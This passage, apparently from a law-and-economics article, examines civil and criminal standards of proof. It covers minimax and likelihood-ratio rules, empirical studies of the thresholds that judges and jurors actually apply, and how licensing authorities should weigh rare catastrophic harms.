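In 2015, Cheng and Michael Pardo replied to the welfare argument, objecting that it rests on contested moral principles, threatens the legitimacy of courts and is nearly impossible to put into practice. Their alternative puts accuracy before welfare. It assumes that courts do not know the base rate and so cannot calculate how many errors a rule will cause in total. Courts can still consider the risk that a defendant who did nothing wrong will have to pay and the risk that a plaintiff with a sound claim will lose. Cheng and Pardo choose the rule that minimizes the larger of these risks, known as the minimax rule, and conclude that it is preponderance.

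If preponderance means a likelihood ratio above 1, the conclusion does not hold for every kind of evidence. The larger of the two risks is minimized when they are equal, because moving the threshold in either direction then increases one of them. But they need not be equal at a likelihood ratio of 1. In the following hypothetical example, three in ten harmful acts leave almost no trace.

| Evidence | Probability if harmful | Probability if benign | Likelihood ratio | Risk of a false negative if liability covers this grade and those above it | Risk of a false positive |
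|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade one | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 | 60% | 2% |
| Grade two | 0.20 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 40% | 10% |
| Grade three | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| Grade four | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0% | 100% |

A court that requires a likelihood ratio above 1 finds liability on evidence of grades one and two. Plaintiffs with sound claims then have a 40% risk of losing, which is the larger of the two error risks. The minimax rule brings both risks to 30% by also finding liability on grade-three evidence, which is twice as likely to come from a benign act as from a harmful one.

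This lowers deterrence, as Demougin and Fluet measure it, from 0.50 to 0.40. If half of the cases involve a harmful act, it also raises the overall error rate from 25% to 30%. But the error rate stays at 30% whatever the base rate is, whereas under the other rule it would rise to 40% if every defendant had done wrong.

The minimax rule in effect chooses a prior too. Schniter (2002) explains in *Hypothesis Testing Minimax Risk and Rule* that it is the best rule under the "least favorable prior", meaning the base rate at which even the best rule makes the most errors. In the table, that base rate is between 67% and 70%. A court using the minimax rule therefore does not start the parties as equals, because it behaves as if about two-thirds of defendants had committed the harmful act.

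The two rules coincide when the two distributions of evidence are mirror images, so that wrongdoers look innocent as often as innocent people look guilty. The least favourable prior is then 50%. The rules can also coincide without perfect symmetry. In the earlier table for surgeons, both risks are 25% at a likelihood ratio of 1, although the distributions are not exact mirror images. The minimax threshold is lower than 1 when harmful acts tend to leave few traces, and higher than 1 when innocent people have little evidence to clear themselves.

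Cheng and Pardo's argument therefore supports a likelihood ratio of 1 only for disputes in which the evidence exposes wrongdoers about as well as it clears the innocent. In other disputes, a court has to choose between equal risks for the two parties and maximum deterrence. The U.S. Supreme Court's usual explanation of preponderance, that the parties should share the risk of error roughly equally, would favour the minimax rule if taken literally. That rule is harder to apply because a lawmaker must know how often every grade of evidence arises to find the point where the risks are equal, while a court using a likelihood ratio of 1 only has to assess the evidence in front of it.

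The minimax result is separate from the familiar result that a 50% threshold minimises the expected number of errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* cites Cheng and Pardo for a proof that the second result holds for any distribution of probabilities across cases. But the second result concerns the posterior probability, which a court cannot calculate without the base rate. The minimax model assumes the base rate is unknown, so a defender of preponderance cannot use both results for the same court.

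### Explanations instead of probabilities

In *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* (2013), Allen and Stein argued that it was a mistake to look for a formula at all. In their view, judges and jurors mostly ask which side's story makes more sense, and are right to do so. They call this approach relative plausibility. A good story is coherent, fits what people know about causes, covers the evidence and explains separate facts together. Allen and Stein think the approach comes naturally to ordinary people and keeps attention on the facts of the case, whereas using mathematical probability replaces those facts with general frequencies.

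Like Cheng, they think the conjunction paradox should not defeat a plaintiff who has proved each element. In their view, a defendant in a contract dispute who says "There was no contract, or if there was, I kept it" has not given an account of what happened, so the court should not weigh that statement against the plaintiff's story.

Pardo's *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof* (2026) gives a recent version of the theory he developed with Allen. He supports it by citing how American judges decide whether a case is strong enough to go to a jury. They check whether an explanation is consistent with the evidence, whether evidence is missing for an important part of it, and whether plausible alternatives remain. Under preponderance, the better explanation wins. In a criminal trial, a plausible innocent explanation can create a reasonable doubt even if the prosecution's explanation is better.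 The theory can thus rank the standards without giving any of them a number.

This is a credible description of how lawyers argue and judges reason, but it does not determine how much more plausible the plaintiff's story should be before the plaintiff wins. That depends on the consequences of a wrong verdict, which Kaplan and Kaplow examined. People who reason with stories can also contradict themselves without noticing. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) therefore defend probability as an aid to fact-finders. They treat probabilities as degrees of belief and argue that a simple model can show where someone's beliefs conflict.

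Allen and Stein also made three criticisms of Kaplow's proposal. They called the cost of the information it requires "essentially, infinite", a more extreme form of an objection that Kaplow had already discussed. They argued that a court should not rely on likelihood ratios when posterior probabilities take account of more information. And they thought that Kaplow had overlooked how much the substantive law already does to separate harmful conduct from useful conduct. The definitions of torts and crimes make liability depend on what people knew when they acted, and accidents, breaches of contract and crimes each have their own combination of rules and burdens. If those rules already make the separation, adjusting the threshold of proof would add less.

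### Kaplow's answers

Kaplow answers the second criticism in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (2013). He rewrites the competing rules in a common form, in which a court finds liability if the likelihood ratio exceeds a critical value. The rules differ only in how they set that value. The last column applies the rules to the earlier river example, assuming that factories commit 1,000 harmful acts and 95,000 benign ones.

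| Rule | Critical likelihood ratio | River example |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior above 50% | Benign acts ÷ harmful acts | 95 |
| Posterior above 75% | 3 × (benign acts ÷ harmful acts) | 285 |
| Even prior odds, or maximum deterrence | 1 | 1 |
| Best threshold with chilling | Marginal loss from chilling ÷ marginal gain from deterrence | 5 |

The figure in the last row is the likelihood ratio at the best threshold in the original example.

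The first and last rows share no term, which restates Kaplow's earlier point that the prior does not show how changing the threshold would affect behaviour. He finds it ironic that many scholars object to priors in court but endorse a standard that requires them, when his own rule does not require priors.

Allen and Stein's criticism is therefore correct for a court that wants to know what happened, but it does not apply to a lawmaker who wants to influence what people do. Cheng's rule avoids the inconsistency Kaplow describes because it sets the prior odds by decree, but as a result, a win under the rule no longer implies that the winning side is probably right.

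Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, addresses the broader claim that courts should put truth first. If finding the truth cost nothing and courts never erred, truth and welfare would rarely conflict. But finding the truth is costly and courts do err, so someone has to decide how much to spend on accuracy, and the goal of truth alone cannot determine the amount. Kaplow compares the problem to building a road up a mountain, where the best route sometimes runs downhill.

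He also argues that simple measures of accuracy can have absurd implications. Closing the courts would reduce the number of mistaken judgments to zero, and some measures of performance would improve if more innocent people came before the courts. These examples work against counting errors, but not against Cheng and Pardo's minimax rule. If the courts closed, every plaintiff with a sound claim would lose, so the larger of the two risks would be 100%. Bringing in more innocent people would not change either risk. The rule is vulnerable to a different objection, that it treats the two errors as equally serious however much harm each does.

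Kaplow accepts that accurate judgments may also improve welfare by making courts more legitimate, by limiting corruption, or simply because people prefer them. Anyone who values accuracy for these reasons can include it among the costs and benefits, much as Demougin and Fluet assigned a separate cost to judicial errors. The remaining dispute is whether accuracy should take priority over everything else in the calculation.

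The 2015 article also bears on Allen and Stein's third criticism. A lawmaker who worries about mistaken sanctions can either narrow the definition of the offence or require stronger proof. Kaplow generally prefers stronger proof, because it tends to remove the weakest cases. For example, exempting small factories from the ban on dumping would protect innocent ones from mistaken fines, but it would also let off those that inspectors had caught dumping. Lawmakers therefore have a reason to adjust the standard of proof even when the substantive law is well designed.

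### Lawsuits, reputation and voters

The models so far concern a single decision at the end of a trial. Kaplow's 2013 article adds an earlier decision, whether to dismiss a case or let it continue, and assumes that continuing is costly. A case should continue if its likelihood ratio is above

[loss from chilling + P(benign) × cost of continuing] / [gain from deterrence − P(harmful) × cost of continuing].

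A higher cost of continuing raises the top of the fraction and lowers the bottom, so the court should demand stronger initial evidence. If the loss and the gain are both 10, and half of the acts are harmful, the critical ratio is 11/9, or about 1.2, when continuing costs 2, and 15/5, or 3, when it costs 10.

No single threshold is right at this stage because the cost of continuing varies from case to case. In Kaplow's example, a case with a likelihood ratio of 2.1 should continue because its critical value is 1.8, while a stronger case with a ratio of 3.7 should end because its critical value is 5.6. The first might require a single witness, and the second a search through a large company's records. The loss and the gain also depend on the early evidence, since being sued is expensive even for people who eventually win, and the prospect of that expense discourages both harmful and benign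 acts.

The optimal threshold of proof can be lower when private plaintiffs decide whether to sue and know more about their cases than the court does. Kaplow (2015) considers a lawmaker who lowers the threshold and adds a filing fee, keeping deterrence unchanged. In some settings, this combination reduces both litigation costs and the chilling of benign conduct.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Plaintiffs who win receive 1,000, and suing costs them 50. Of the people who suffer a harmful act, 80% have a strong case and win 55% of the time, while 20% have a weak one and win 30% of the time. People who sue over a benign act win 10% of the time. Everyone sues, so the expected sanction is 500 for a harmful act and 100 for a benign one. The lawmaker then lowers the standard of proof, which raises the three success rates to 62.5%, 34% and 15%, and charges plaintiffs a fee of 300.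 Suing now costs 350, and only plaintiffs with strong cases expect to recover more than that, so only they sue. The expected sanction for a harmful act is still 0.8 × 625, or 500, but the sanction for a benign act falls to zero. Innocent people are better protected despite the lower standard because the fee keeps bad claims out of court. The fee would not have this effect if plaintiffs could not tell good claims from bad ones.

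Deffains and Fluet find that concern for reputation moves the threshold in the other direction, making the best standard stricter than preponderance. The surgeons' example suggests one reason, which is that a stricter standard makes judgments of liability less common but more damaging to a surgeon's reputation. Suppose 80% of surgeons are careful, and the public sees only the verdict. If courts find liability on grade one alone, the stricter standard, the public will think a surgeon who loses is 69% likely to be careless, compared with 13% for one who wins. If liability also covers grade two, the figures are 43% and 8%.

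With both effects included, a surgeon who chooses low care rather than high care can expect the public's estimate of the probability that he is careless to be 23 percentage points higher under the stricter standard and 18 points higher under the laxer one. Damages of $100,000 still give a stronger incentive under the laxer standard. The stricter one is better overall if being thought certainly careless would cost a surgeon more than about $200,000. Its reputational advantage disappears if most surgeons are careless, because the public then learns little from a lost lawsuit. If only 20% are careful, the figures are 11 points under the stricter standard and 18 under the laxer one.

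In *Accuracy and Preferences for Legal Error*, Mungan, Obidzinski and Oytana (2020) assume that electoral pressure determines the procedure, rather than a lawmaker who chooses the best one. The resulting threshold for conviction is lower than the optimal one, so there are too many convictions, but it is higher than the threshold that would maximize deterrence. They also find that when the procedure follows the median voter's preferences, more accurate evidence can make society worse off. Voters may respond to better evidence by supporting a worse balance between wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, whereas a lawmaker choosing the best procedure could ignore any improvement that did no good.

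## What experiments and field studies show, 1971 to 2026

The comparisons so far all depend on judges and jurors applying the legal threshold. Demougin and Fluet's model also implies that a false positive weakens deterrence as much as a false negative, and Kaplow's results depend on how much useful activity people give up for fear of a mistaken sanction. Since the late 1960s, researchers have studied how people understand the legal standards, but they know much less about the other two questions.

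### The probabilities that judges and jurors name

Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, asked judges, jurors and students to translate the legal phrases into chances out of ten. About 350 state and federal judges answered by post. The 69 jurors, on regular jury duty in Champaign County, Illinois, and the 88 sociology students answered after listening to a recorded homicide trial and deliberating in small groups.

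*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) put similar questions to 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. It compared their answers with those from the nine-phrase survey that Kaplow cites, which C.M.A. McCauliff had conducted with 195 federal judges for a 1982 article. The average answers were as follows.

| Who answered | Preponderance | Clear and convincing | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
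|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, 1971 | 61% | not reported | 89% |
| Jurors, 1971 | 77% | not reported | 79% |
| Students, 1971 | 76% | not reported | 89% |
| Federal judges, 1982 | about 55% | 75% | 90% |
| Judges, 2007–2012 | 54% | 73% | 90% |

Judges come close to the textbook meaning of preponderance. More than half of those in the 1971 survey chose 5.5, the lowest mark above 5 on a scale that moved in half points. On average, the jurors hardly distinguished the civil standard from the criminal one. A claim with a 60% probability would have satisfied 77% of the judges but only 19% of the jurors. The judges did not expect jurors to be so demanding and guessed that a jury would require about 62%.

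If jurors require 77%, preponderance works in jury trials much like the intermediate standard. In the earlier caseload of 300 lawsuits, the number of plaintiffs who wrongly lose would rise from 30 to 90. The jurors also disagreed widely. Ten of the 69 named 55% or less, and 22 named 90% or more, so the outcome of a moderately strong claim could depend on who sat on the jury.

These figures come from one county, and the jurors had just deliberated on a homicide, which may have kept the criminal standard in their minds. More importantly, a survey records how people interpret a phrase, and they may apply a different threshold when they decide cases. A judge can give the correct answer, "just over 50%", without ever having used that threshold.

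### The thresholds that people act on

To estimate the standard of proof people apply, researchers compare their verdicts with how strongly they believe the claim. One method has two groups read the same case, with the first giving only verdicts and the second only the probability that the claim is true. If 60% of the first group find for the plaintiff, the researcher ranks the second group's probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the one 60% of the way down as the threshold. This works only if the two groups hold similar beliefs and the participants apply roughly the same threshold.

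Zamir and Ritov (2012), in *Loss Aversion, Omission Bias, and the Burden of Proof in Civil Litigation*, concluded from their experiments that the actual civil standard is most likely above 51%. In an experiment about a disputed loan, they estimated a threshold of 70% for Israeli trial lawyers, whose legal system uses preponderance.

Schweizer (2013), in *The civil standard of proof*, adapted the loan case for Switzerland, where the law requires the judge's full conviction. In his version, a man claims he lent a friend 20,000 francs. He has no written contract, but he has evidence of a matching bank deposit, and witnesses heard talk of a loan. Schweizer asked 160 judges and judicial clerks from the cantons of Bern and Zurich for a verdict and their degree of belief in the claim. He also gave the case to 247 members of the German public.

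When asked what full conviction requires, the Swiss court members gave a median answer of 91%, but their verdicts suggested a lower threshold. In a statistical model that pooled them with the public, a participant who was 63% convinced was as likely to grant the claim as to reject it (margin of error about 59% to 67%). The model found no significant difference between court members and the public. The 63% figure is a little below the Israeli one, although Swiss doctrine sets a far higher standard. This adds an empirical reason to doubt that the civil-law standard is as demanding in practice as Demougin and Fluet's explanation of it assumed.

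Individual judges' thresholds may differ from the 63% figure, with some granting claims at 52% and others only at 80%. Participants may also have adjusted their stated belief to fit their verdict, though changing the order of the two questions made no difference. Because nobody knows whether the fictional loan existed, the study cannot show how many errors a 63% threshold would produce.

Schweizer also tested the premise that mistaken awards and mistaken denials are equally serious. He asked 47 judges, clerks and conciliation officers to imagine spending 100,000 francs on preventing any of the four possible outcomes of a loan dispute. Thirty-four spent half on preventing each error. In Kaplan's formula, the average allocation gives a threshold of 51%. This supports Harlan's view in *Winship* that the two errors are equally serious in a private suit for money, at least in the case Schweizer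 described. The parties in that case had similar wealth and income, which removes one of the main reasons for treating their losses differently.

If lawyers and judges regard the errors as equal, they should not require 63% or 70%. One possible explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A defendant who has to pay suffers a loss, while a plaintiff who recovers nothing only misses a gain. Psychologists often estimate that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as gains. Using that estimate as the ratio of error costs in Kaplan's formula gives a threshold of 2.25/3.25, or 69%, almost exactly the Israeli lawyers' figure.

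The match may be a coincidence. Zamir and Ritov think loss aversion could justify a higher standard, but they attribute the one they observed to omission bias. This is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by failing to act. They also asked about a version in which the alleged borrower sues for a declaration that he owes nothing. Granting that request takes no money from anyone, so loss aversion should lower the threshold, but they found no difference.

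Schweizer's evidence on whether loss aversion raises the threshold for granting a claim is mixed. He measured each participant's loss aversion with hypothetical coin tosses. For a 40-year-old male court member who was 55% convinced by the lender, the model predicts a probability of granting the claim of about 47% without loss aversion and about 25% with strong loss aversion. But in the declaration version, the estimated threshold rose to 86% instead of falling. Only 16 of 135 participants granted that request, so the estimate is imprecise.

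### Does the instruction change the verdict?

Experiments disagree about whether a lawmaker can move people's thresholds by changing the instruction, even if those thresholds differ from the official one. Kagehiro and Stanton (1985), reviewed in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, gave student mock jurors either the usual legal definitions of the standards of proof or numerical ones of 51%, 71% and 91%. Changing the legal definition had no effect on verdicts, but a higher numerical standard made the students less likely to find against the defendant.

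A later experiment, reported in *Jurors' Use of Standards of Proof in Decisions about Punitive Damages* and discussed on the blog Economic Analysis of Law (2012), had mock jurors read summaries of two personal injury trials and decide whether the defendant was liable for punitive damages. They were as likely to impose liability under proof beyond a reasonable doubt as under preponderance, and stating the standard in numbers rather than words made a negligible difference. The study suggests that people put less effort into thinking when the material is complicated or ambiguous. Lariviere's Canadian master's thesis, *Mock Jurors Made Mistakes Assigning Liability* (2015), likewise concluded that participants disregarded the civil standard, even when it was stated clearly.

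Such results are hard to interpret without knowing what the participants believed. Raising the standard from 50% to 95% can change the verdict only of someone whose belief lies between those figures. If most participants who read a trial summary think the claim is 30% likely, or 98% likely, most verdicts will be the same under both standards even if everyone follows the instruction perfectly. To test whether jurors follow the instruction, an experiment needs a case that leaves many participants between 50% and 95% sure.

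Asking for a probability may also affect the verdict. Among Simon and Mahan's jurors, 38% of those who estimated the probability of guilt before giving a verdict said "guilty", compared with 51% of those who gave the verdict first. Among the students, the figures were 9% and 20%. Simon and Mahan think translating a belief into a number makes people more cautious. But each group had only 32 to 44 people, so neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

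In patent cases, a jury instruction may change verdicts in a way a court did not intend. When the company i4i sued Microsoft for infringing its patent, Microsoft argued that it should need only a preponderance of the evidence to prove the patent invalid. In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court kept the clear and convincing standard, but added that a judge may tell the jury to consider that the Patent Office never saw some of the evidence.

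Schwartz and Seaman (2013), in *Standards of Proof in Civil Litigation*, tested the effect of this addition. According to Chicago IP Litigation's *Microsoft v. i4i* (2012), participants read the facts and a summary of each side's arguments, then received one of three instructions at random: preponderance, clear and convincing evidence, or clear and convincing evidence with the extra sentence about the Patent Office. Mock jurors who received the extra sentence found the patent invalid at a rate that Schwartz and Seaman could not distinguish from the rate under preponderance. They suggest that Microsoft may have obtained in practice the lower standard it had failed to win in court.

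Finding no difference between two instructions does not prove that they are equivalent, and people reading a summary alone do not deliberate or hear lawyers argue about the standard. Still, the experiment follows Kaplow's recommendation to choose an instruction by its measured effect instead of its literal meaning. On this evidence, a lawmaker who wanted jurors to demand more than a preponderance could not rely on the words "clear and convincing" alone, because another sentence in the instruction might cancel their effect.

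Judges can also respond to doubt by adjusting the size of the sanction, which most of the models hold fixed. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Miscarriages of Justice in Judges' Mind* (Ottone 2025), participants acting as judges chose both the verdict and the severity of the punishment. They responded to the risk of either kind of error and seemed to use leniency to compensate for it.

If real courts do the same, a lower threshold may deter less than the models predict. In the river example, a lower threshold raised the expected sanctions for toxic and harmless discharges from 100 and 10 to 110 and 12. If courts, now less sure of their verdicts, also cut the fine from 2,000 to 1,800, the expected sanctions become 99 and 10.8. The reform would deter slightly less dumping than before and still chill more harmless discharges.

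### Wrongful sanctions in the laboratory

*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) tested in two experiments whether punishing the innocent (false positives) and missing the guilty (false negatives) weaken deterrence equally. Participants chose whether to steal from one another, and the probability of each error varied.

Rizzolli and Stanca found that punishing the innocent and failing to punish the guilty both led to more theft, but punishing the innocent had the stronger effect. Ordinary expected utility theory explained the whole difference. Factors outside that theory, such as a particular dislike of wrongful punishment, had no significant role.

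An invented example shows how expected utility can produce this result. Someone with 100 can steal 44, and the fine is 64. The value of money to this person is its square root, so each additional unit matters less than the one before. If they stay honest and are wrongly fined, their money falls from 100 to 36 and its value from 10 to 6, a loss of 4. If they steal and are fined, their money falls from 144 to 80 and its value from 12 to about 8.9, a loss of about 3.1. The same fine matters less after the theft because the person is richer. Each percentage point of false-positive risk therefore weakens the reason to stay honest about 1.3 times as much as each point of false-negative risk.

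This would raise the deterrence-maximising threshold from a likelihood ratio of 1 to about 1.3. The surgeons in the four-grade example would be unaffected, because grade-two evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and still improves deterrence. If false positives did twice as much damage as false negatives, only grade-one evidence should lead to liability.

Other experiments use a public-goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common fund and the authorities can punish those who contribute too little. Grechenig and colleagues showed in 2010 that errors in punishment greatly weaken deterrence in such a game. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2016), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, found that the two kinds of error reduced cooperation about equally, as the basic model predicts. But when players could choose which error to prevent, they preferred to prevent the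 punishment of people who had contributed. This preference was no stronger than would be expected if players only wanted to maximise their own income, so the experiment provides no evidence of a separate aversion to punishing the innocent.

*In dubio pro reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014) offers several theoretical reasons why punishing the innocent might damage deterrence more than acquitting the guilty does, including risk aversion, loss aversion and emotions such as indignation. It uses these reasons to justify a higher standard of proof in criminal cases than in civil ones. The distinction is plausible where defendants can insure against civil damages, since insured defendants have less reason to fear the risk itself and nobody can insure against prison.

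Laboratory experiments can vary the rate of one type of error while holding the other constant, which no court can do. But they usually tell participants the probabilities of punishment, whereas few surgeons know how often courts find careful colleagues liable. The sums at stake are also small. And a person who declines to steal in the laboratory gives up nothing useful, so the theft experiments cannot measure how much the risk of liability discourages useful conduct.

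### How much useful activity does liability discourage?

Kaplow takes his main examples of chilling from medicine and cites two American studies from 2005. In *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment*, Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties, including surgery, obstetrics and emergency medicine. Of the 824 who replied, 93% said they practised defensive medicine. More relevant to chilling, 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up procedures prone to complications or avoiding patients with complex problems.

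The loss in Kaplow's condition is the number of useful acts at the margin multiplied by their value, which this share, though large, does not measure. A patient whom one surgeon turns away may find an equally good one, or none. The doctors also had an interest in reporting that lawsuits were harming medicine, and they answered at a time when malpractice insurance in the state was unusually expensive.

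*Impact of Malpractice Reforms on the Supply of Physician Services*, by Kessler, Sage and Becker, compared American states between 1985 and 2001. It found that reforms directly limiting malpractice awards, such as caps on damages, increased the supply of physicians by 3.3% within three years. This is better evidence than doctors' opinions that liability discourages people from practising. However, the study does not separate the fear of mistaken judgments from the fear of deserved ones. Some of the additional doctors may have been careless ones whom the old rules had kept away, and keeping them away would count as deterrence rather than chilling in Kaplow's model.

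*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) makes a cleaner comparison than the earlier work. It compares American soldiers on active duty, who cannot sue over treatment in military hospitals, with their family members, who can. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The extra spending under liability reflects too much care, the problem Fluet described, and the study does not show how many patients a doctor would refuse to treat. Because removing the threat of a lawsuit altogether changed spending by only about 5%, a modest change in the standard of proof would presumably change it by less, at least among salaried military doctors.

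Georgia raised the standard of proof in 2005, when it began requiring patients who sued over emergency care to prove gross negligence, a more serious failing than ordinary negligence, by clear and convincing evidence. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman and colleagues, 2014) studied Medicare patients in Georgia and in Texas and South Carolina, which had also adopted a gross negligence rule. Compared with neighbouring states, none of the three reduced its use of advanced scans or its rate of hospital admissions. Charges per visit fell by 3.6% in Georgia but not in the other two.

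The comparison is too weak to show that Georgia's higher standard of proof caused the difference, because Georgia changed the definition of the wrong and the proof required at the same time, and the same legislation capped some damages. None of these medical studies isolates a change in the standard of proof.

*E.M.D. Sales* may make such a study possible, because the ruling lowered the standard of proof in one federal region without changing the definition of the overtime exemption. Researchers could compare how employers there and elsewhere classified workers before and after the ruling.

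Comparing verdicts would be less informative, because workers and employers will settle different cases once they expect a different standard. A fall in the number of exempt workers found to be owed overtime could also mean either fewer false positives or more false negatives, and court records alone would not show which.

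## Deciding on future conduct when the harm could be catastrophic

Courts that award damages or impose fines judge past acts, whereas a licensing authority decides whether something may happen at all. Drivers, doctors and nuclear power plants need licences, large mergers may need advance approval, and a court can forbid future conduct by injunction. Kaplow analysed these permission decisions separately in 2012. He found that the prior and the truth about the individual case are both central to deciding what may go ahead, although they hardly matter when the aim is to deter.

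### Permitting instead of punishing

A fine for dumping toxic waste can deter factories, but it does not take the waste out of the river. Refusing a permit directly prevents the harm if the discharge would have been toxic, but blocks a useful activity if it would have been harmless, so it matters whether the authority is right about the particular factory.

The prior matters for the same reason. Demougin and Fluet wanted courts to ignore it to preserve the incentive to take care, but a pure permission decision involves no such incentive. Kaplow warns that unease about priors would do real damage here, and compares ignoring them to interpreting a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

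The benefits lost also differ between fines and permit refusals. A fine deters only the factories that gain least from dumping. An authority that cannot observe these gains will refuse permits without regard to them, so the loss from a refusal is the average benefit of the activity, not the marginal benefit. If nobody changes their behaviour in anticipation of the decision, moving the threshold changes neither the mix of applications nor the cost of each error. Kaplan's error-cost formula, which Kaplow considered inadequate for sanctions, works in that case.

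### Harm as a multiple of benefit

Suppose that every activity under consideration yields a benefit b, and that the harmful ones also cause harm h. Refusing a benign activity loses b. Refusing a harmful one avoids h but gives up b, for a net gain of h − b. If p is the posterior probability that the activity is harmful, refusal is better when

p × (h − b) > (1 − p) × b,

which simplifies to

p > b/h.

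An applicant must therefore show that the probability of safety is at least 1 − b/h. Requiring an objector to show that the probability of harm exceeds b/h would be practically the same rule.

The table gives the threshold for four levels of harm. The last three columns show how strong the applicant's evidence must be, measured by how many times more probable that evidence is if the activity is safe than if it is harmful.

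| Harm compared with benefit | Required probability of safety | Evidence needed, 1% prior of harm | Evidence needed, 10% prior | Evidence needed, 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 4 times | 75% | 0.03 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 20 times | 95% | 0.19 | 2.1 | 19 |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | 10.1 | 111 | 999 |

Preponderance is right only when the harm is twice the benefit, and a 95% standard only when the harm is twenty times the benefit. Where the table shows a figure below 1, the applicant should win even if the evidence points somewhat towards harm.

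A "harmful" activity need not be certain to cause a disaster. If a faulty reactor has a 10% chance of an accident that would cost 10,000b, the expected harm h is 1,000b. When the harm is this large, it also matters little whether harmful and safe activities are equally beneficial. If the faulty design were cheaper and so yielded 2b, the authority should still refuse permission once the probability of harm reaches about 0.1%.

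The threshold can also be very lenient. In one of Kaplow's examples from 2013, an activity initially has an 80% chance of being harmful, and evidence that is ten times as probable if the activity is harmful as if it is benign raises that chance to about 98%. But the authority should still allow the activity if mistakenly forbidding a benign one does 100 times as much harm as forbidding a harmful one does good. In his opposite example, a patient has a 20% chance of an illness and the test result is uninformative. Treatment is still clearly right if it would save a sick patient's life and the harm to a healthy patient would be only a hundredth as large as that benefit. Kaplow likewise argues that driving tests should be stricter for people who will transport hazardous substances.

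Regulators such as zoning boards and drug agencies already seem to weigh harms against benefits, and an American court considering a permanent injunction must look at irreparable injury, the balance of hardships and the public interest. Kaplow presumes, without surveying agencies, that they do not apply the preponderance standard to such decisions. He finds it notable that the law uses explicit cost-benefit reasoning where a probability test would be most nearly right, and uses a probability test where it would be least accurate as a guide to the right decision.

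### Evidence about rare harms

Strong evidence of safety can be hard to obtain even when a design passes every test. Suppose that all safe reactor designs pass a certain test, and that one in ten unsafe designs also passes. If the probability of harm starts at 10%, passing one test lowers it to 1.1%. Passing a second, independent test lowers it to 0.11%, still just above the 0.1% limit for a harm of 1,000b, and passing a third lowers it to about 0.01%.

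However, if one unsafe design in a hundred has a flaw that none of the tests can detect, a safe design is at most 100 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass every test. The applicant needs a ratio of 111, so more tests of the same kind will not be enough. The applicant would need a different kind of test, or would have to show that fewer designs are unsafe in the first place.

An objector who has to prove danger by a preponderance faces an even harder task when harm is rare. From a 1% prior, the evidence must be more than 99 times as probable if the activity is harmful as if it is safe. If no objector can produce such evidence, the authority will approve every application. With a harm of 1,000b, 100 approvals yield benefits of 100b and an expected harm of 1,000b, so refusing them all would have been better by 900b. The 0.1% limit would avoid this loss but still allow approval for any applicant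 whose evidence is at least 10.1 times as probable if the activity is safe as if it is harmful.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, studies the tools American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit violence if released before trial. In most places, the police arrest between 2% and 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before their trial. For a "high risk" label to be right half the time at a rate of 3%, future offenders must be about 32 times as likely as other defendants to receive it. Pollanen puts the ratio for current tools at about 2 to 6. Rescaling the scores to match observed frequencies does not help, because it leaves the ranking of defendants unchanged.

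Even at a ratio of 6, only about 16% of the defendants with the label would later be arrested for violence. Courts would have to detain more than six people to prevent one such arrest. Pollanen uses 50% as an analogy and does not claim that the law requires it. Under the b/h rule, 16% would justify detention if the violence prevented were more than 6.4 times as bad as detaining one person until trial. Someone who thinks it is only three times as bad should require a probability of 33%, which these tools cannot provide.

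### Waiting instead of refusing

Refusal need not be permanent. If the authority can reconsider in a year, the applicant loses only the value of that year, which can be called d. Suppose that a harmful activity has a probability q of being exposed by further research during the year, and that the authority then permits everything that research has not exposed. Waiting is better than immediate permission when

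p × q × (h − b + d) > d.

A temporary refusal can be right at probabilities of harm far too low to justify a permanent one. For a reactor that would run for 40 years, one year of operation is worth about b/40. If the harm is 1,000b and a year of research is certain to expose an unsafe design, waiting is better whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.0025%, compared with 0.1% for a permanent ban. If the harm is only 2b, waiting is better above 2.4%, while a permanent ban is better only above 50%.

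The result depends on the chance that research will expose the danger. If that chance is only 10%, the two thresholds for waiting rise to 0.025% and 24%. If it is zero, waiting only postpones the same decision. An authority that renews the delay every year without learning anything has in effect banned the conduct permanently.

The American economists Kenneth Arrow and Kenneth's co-author Anthony Fisher examined irreversible damage to nature in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974).

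They concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity to some extent. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains the reasoning with the example of a forest that a government can preserve or turn into farmland. Farming has a known value, but the forest may or may not turn out to contain valuable genetic information.

In a hypothetical example, clearing a forest for farming yields 50 in the first period and 100 in the second, for a total of 150. The forest yields 20 in the first period and then either 200 or 20, with equal probability. Committing now to preserve it permanently has an expected value of 20 + 110 = 130, so clearing it is the better immediate commitment. But a government that waits one period can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if not, which has an expected value of 20 + (200 + 100)/2 = 170. Economists call the gain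 of 20 over clearing immediately the quasi-option value.

Waiting is best in the original example only because clearing is irreversible. If cleared land could turn back into the same forest, the government could farm it at once and restore it later if that proved worthwhile, for an expected value of 200. The case for waiting also depends on whether waiting provides the information. If a drug's rare side effect will show up only after many patients have taken it, the regulator may learn more from a limited release than from a delay.

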